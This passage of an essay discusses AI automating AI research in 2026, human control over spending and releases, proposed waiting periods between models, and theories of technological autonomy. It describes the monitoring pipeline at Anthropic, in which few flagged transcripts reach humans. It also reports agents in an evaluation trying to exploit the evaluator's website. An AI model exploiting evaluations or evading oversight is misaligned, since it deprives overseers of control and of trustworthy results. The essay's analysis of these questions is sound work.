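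METR measures AI progress by a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human takes on tasks that the model can complete half the time. In March 2025 the horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. Real jobs are often harder to specify. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *Our latest work* listed a test of six leading models on Epoch's own tasks, in which no model met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

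The most striking single result is OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, published in September 2026. It is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. The problem is whether the equations that describe how fluids flow can break down. About 10,000 agents took 88 hours to prove that they can, with speeds becoming infinite under a smooth outside force, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). That is about 880,000 agent-hours, as many hours as one person would work in 440 years. But mathematicians posed the problem, and they may also have influenced OpenAI's choice of method. Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and a mathematician at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

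Machines also do much of the checking. A computer verified every step of the Navier–Stokes proof, so people had to check only that the formal statement meant what mathematicians intended. Checking is harder without such a proof. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, and they took more than a billion actions that month. According to KSL, automatic screening blocked about one in 47,000 of these actions, or more than 20,000. IT之家 reports that a separate system flags some 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, but that only the 50 or so most serious reach a human reviewer. People therefore set the rules and judge a few hard cases, which they rely on AI to find. Anthropic says that human review of code has already become a bottleneck.

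People still have the most control over spending and model releases. Investors and managers decide how much computing power to buy and what to use it for. In a sample week in July, Anthropic used about 6 per cent of its research computing for safety work, by a conservative count. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the company's view that computing power is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, which would make it a good target for outside pressure. Companies choose when to release a model, though in June 2026 the American government overruled one of them.

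### Research without labour and research without purposes

All this is good evidence that AI companies are moving towards research without human labour, but there is much less evidence of research without human purposes. Although ten thousand agents did the work on Navier–Stokes, people had wanted the answer for decades and a company decided to pay for it. If somebody uses AI to develop a weapon, a person has likewise chosen the goal, and the weapon is no more autonomous than one made by hired chemists.

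Agents sometimes act in ways nobody asked for. Epoch AI reported three events in October 2026 in which agents taking part in another organization's evaluation attempted to exploit its website. In September, OpenAI disclosed six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models. These failures of control could become serious, but an agent that misbehaves during a task is still far from choosing a research programme and obtaining the resources for it.

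Technology could become autonomous in Ellul's sense sooner, because that requires only that people stop making a difference. Suppose an AI agent proposes a training method that a manager would need a month to understand, and a rival will have something similar in a week. The manager approves it without understanding it. This fits the social-shaping reply, since a person made the decision, but anyone else in the manager's position would probably have made the same one. The more research AI does, the more often people will have to choose between understanding a result and keeping up with rivals.

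Winner's reverse adaptation is plausible too. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, works best where a computer can check success, as in coding and mathematics. Newsroom America notes that it is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a new research direction. If AI makes checkable questions much easier to answer, laboratories may drift towards asking them. Nobody has shown that this is happening, but historians of science could look for it by comparing what researchers work on before and after AI takes over much of the work.

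### Attempts at control in 2026

Some of the people closest to this research have asked for it to slow down. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the leading companies to coordinate a slowdown. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), from November, proposes a law requiring risk assessments and outside testing, with independent evaluators inside the companies. The law would also let governments block risky training and make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

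The waiting period is the proposal most relevant to autonomy because it would limit how fast AI can improve AI. Suppose a company normally takes six months to produce a much stronger model. If AI makes the research twice as fast, the work takes three months, and a 75-day wait brings the total to about five and a half. If AI makes the research ten times as fast, the work takes about 18 days, and the wait makes up most of the cycle. However fast the research becomes, a wait of 60 to 90 days would allow at most four to six such models a year.

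A rule like this needs a way to tell when one model is much stronger than another. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Companies would commit not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea but sees drawbacks in basing limits on loss. Pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, so a company could presumably stay within the limit and keep improving its models in that stage.

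Governments have not yet made these requests and proposals law, but the June intervention was an actual use of power. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on 1 July. A government can evidently take a leading AI model off the market. But the withdrawal lasted under three weeks and did the company little visible commercial harm. TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI' as it grabs most revenue* reports that in July Anthropic still received 65.1 per cent of what customers spent on AI models through one large online service. The intervention also controlled only who could use the models, and taking a model away from customers does not by itself stop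 its maker from using it for research.

Competition may well make such controls temporary, as Dafoe's theory would predict. Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but that a pause by one company would mostly change who was ahead. Training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, and a developer that continued in secret could take the lead. The rivals are also in several countries. 吕 reports that the founder of the Chinese company Zhipu said in September 2026 that an agent running on one of its models had, in two weeks, done most of the work of adapting another model to Chinese chips.

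Competition can also strengthen control. Governments have export controls largely because they have rivals, and the American government used these controls in June. 吕 also argues that once one company publishes figures on how much of its research AI does, others that stay silent may look as if they are hiding something. This pressure is more likely to make companies disclose information than show restraint, but restraint would be hard to verify without that information. Even a temporary control can give people time to develop a defence.

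### Three views of who is steering

*The future of AI is already written* (2025), an essay from the start-up Mechanize, takes the most determinist view. It compares civilization to a stream running into a valley, where barriers can delay the water but can't change where it ends up. Its evidence includes simultaneous inventions, and the cities, roads and markets that Spanish invaders found in Mexico in 1519, which people there had developed without contact with Europe. The essay concludes that AI able to replace human workers entirely is inevitable because it would be far more useful than AI that only assists them, and that people can choose only whether to bring it about sooner.

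The Mexican comparison is good evidence that separate societies find similar solutions to common problems. But the Aztecs had no iron tools and used wheels only on small figurines, so the convergence was incomplete after thousands of years. The comparison, like the lists of simultaneous discoveries, covers things that many people wanted, so it supports a prediction about profitable AI much better than one about a black ball. Mechanize hopes to automate all work and would gain if people stopped resisting, which is a reason to check its argument carefully, though it doesn't make the argument wrong. Even if the technologies we end up with were fixed in advance, Bostrom's point about timing would still apply.

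The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend nearly the opposite view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They regard AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they reject the idea that it will determine its own future. They distinguish inventing AI methods from building products with them, and both from the slow process of changing how organizations work. Factories took decades to benefit much from electric motors because owners had to rearrange buildings and jobs around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace and more and more human work to consist of supervising it.

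The figures from Anthropic partly support them, since its engineers increasingly direct and review work they used to do themselves. In November 2026, according to Newsroom America, Kapoor said he was not surprised that models did worse on METR's open-ended tasks, and called for much more work to understand them. The speed of the change inside AI companies fits their account less well. The people who build the tool there also use it and can rearrange their own jobs, so most of the usual delays disappear.

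Slow adoption would give workers, schools and hospitals time to adjust, but it would do little about a Type-1 vulnerability, which a few hundred malicious early adopters could exploit. Narayanan and Kapoor would counter misuse by strengthening defences outside the AI system, which is close to Bostrom's recommendation to speed up protective technology.

Jedlička puts less weight on delay and more on resistance. The paper examines two scenarios in which AI slowly deprives people of power, one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and one by Jan Kulveit and colleagues. In both, each harm makes the next more likely. Jedlička objects that the scenarios leave out how people would slow the process by noticing what is happening and organizing. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. Countries would also respond differently,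 so a single worldwide loss of power is unlikely.

People may react before the technology arrives, because they act on what they expect. A bank can fail because its customers expect it to. Jedlička calls the AI equivalent a "social singularity", a break in social life caused by the expectation of self-improving AI. If enough people believed a prediction of runaway AI and stopped the research, the prediction could turn out false.

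The events of 2026 look like the beginning of such a reaction. Employees, company leaders and governments have all responded to self-improving AI before anyone has built it. But Jedlička's definition requires a reaction strong enough to redirect the technology, and a withdrawal of less than three weeks hardly qualifies. The theory is also hard to use for forecasting. Jedlička grants that suppressed unrest might strengthen the existing order, that people may ignore the warnings, and that, because of survivorship bias, past escapes from technological traps don't guarantee future ones. The theory gives a good reason not to assume that weak governance will persist, but it can't be used to estimate how likely governance is to improve in time.

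### What faster research does to the hypothesis

The attainment claim has no deadline, so faster research alone does not support it. AI matters to this claim only if it lets people reach things that nobody would otherwise have reached, and in that respect it probably helps the defender. In the orchard model of discovery, scientists gave one branch a hundredth of the usual attention, and most of its apples stayed on the tree. With a hundred times as many pickers, an average of one would reach for each apple on that branch, giving each apple a 63 per cent chance of being picked. Cheap AI labour could supply those pickers. It would also make Bostrom's "tiny effort" easier for a small group to make.

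But AI researchers may be easier to steer away from dangerous work than human ones, which supports the critics. Thousands of human scientists would each have to decide not to work on mirror bacteria. Thousands of AI agents may all be copies of one model, so if its maker trains it to refuse and the training works, they will all refuse. Attention to dangerous research could then fall much faster than the total number of researchers rises. This protection fails if even one capable model without such training is widely available, so it depends on the companies and countries that care least about the danger.

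The track record is less informative about AI-driven research, because a history of human tinkering is a poor guide to a directed search by thousands of agents. AI systems have so far produced results without a disaster, but this adds little to the record, since results such as a theorem about fluids could hardly have been black balls.

Faster research also brings risk forward. Suppose there have been 1,000 safe inventions so far and people make ten a year. Laplace's formula gives a chance of about 9 per cent that at least one of the next decade's 100 inventions is a black ball. Doubling the pace raises that chance to about 17 per cent, and a tenfold increase raises it to about 50 per cent. The faster pace puts the same risks into fewer years without making any single invention more dangerous, so the harm from speed depends mostly on whether people need those years to prepare.

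The effect on governance is therefore the most important of the three. The best estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarizes the finding as saying that development is about twice as fast as a year earlier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and says that METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI and saw no bottleneck that would stop it from increasing. Outsiders can't fully check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

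The earlier example, in which governments have ten years' warning of a black ball and need eight to respond, gives a rough idea of what this could mean. Faster research shortens the warning, but governments still need eight years to respond. The table applies METR's range to this example, using the yearly hazard of 0.2 from the earlier model of a slow government.

| Pace of research | Warning | Years without protection | Chance of surviving them |
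|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times as fast | 7.7 years | 0.3 | 94% |
| Twice as fast | 5 years | 3 | 55% |
| Three times as fast | 3.3 years | 4.7 | 39% |

The table probably exaggerates the danger for fields other than AI, because METR's range describes one company's work on software. Anthropic cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing according to which the slowest parts of a process limit the speed of the whole. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast, the overall speed-up is

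1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If growing cells and waiting for results takes half the time in a biology project, doing the rest ten times as fast makes the whole project only 1.8 times as fast. Even infinitely fast thinking would at most double its speed. Mathematics has no such limit, which is partly why AI has advanced so far there.

The same law applies to the response. Suppose half of the governments' eight years goes on developing a defence and half on negotiating and passing laws. If AI doubles the speed of research everywhere, the defence takes two years instead of four, but negotiating and passing laws still takes four because, as Anthropic puts it, AI "can't hold elections sooner than a constitution dictates". The response now takes six years and the warning is only five years, which leaves a year without protection and an 82 per cent chance of surviving it. Governments could close that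 gap by negotiating while the researchers are still at work. The whole response would then take four years, one year less than the warning.
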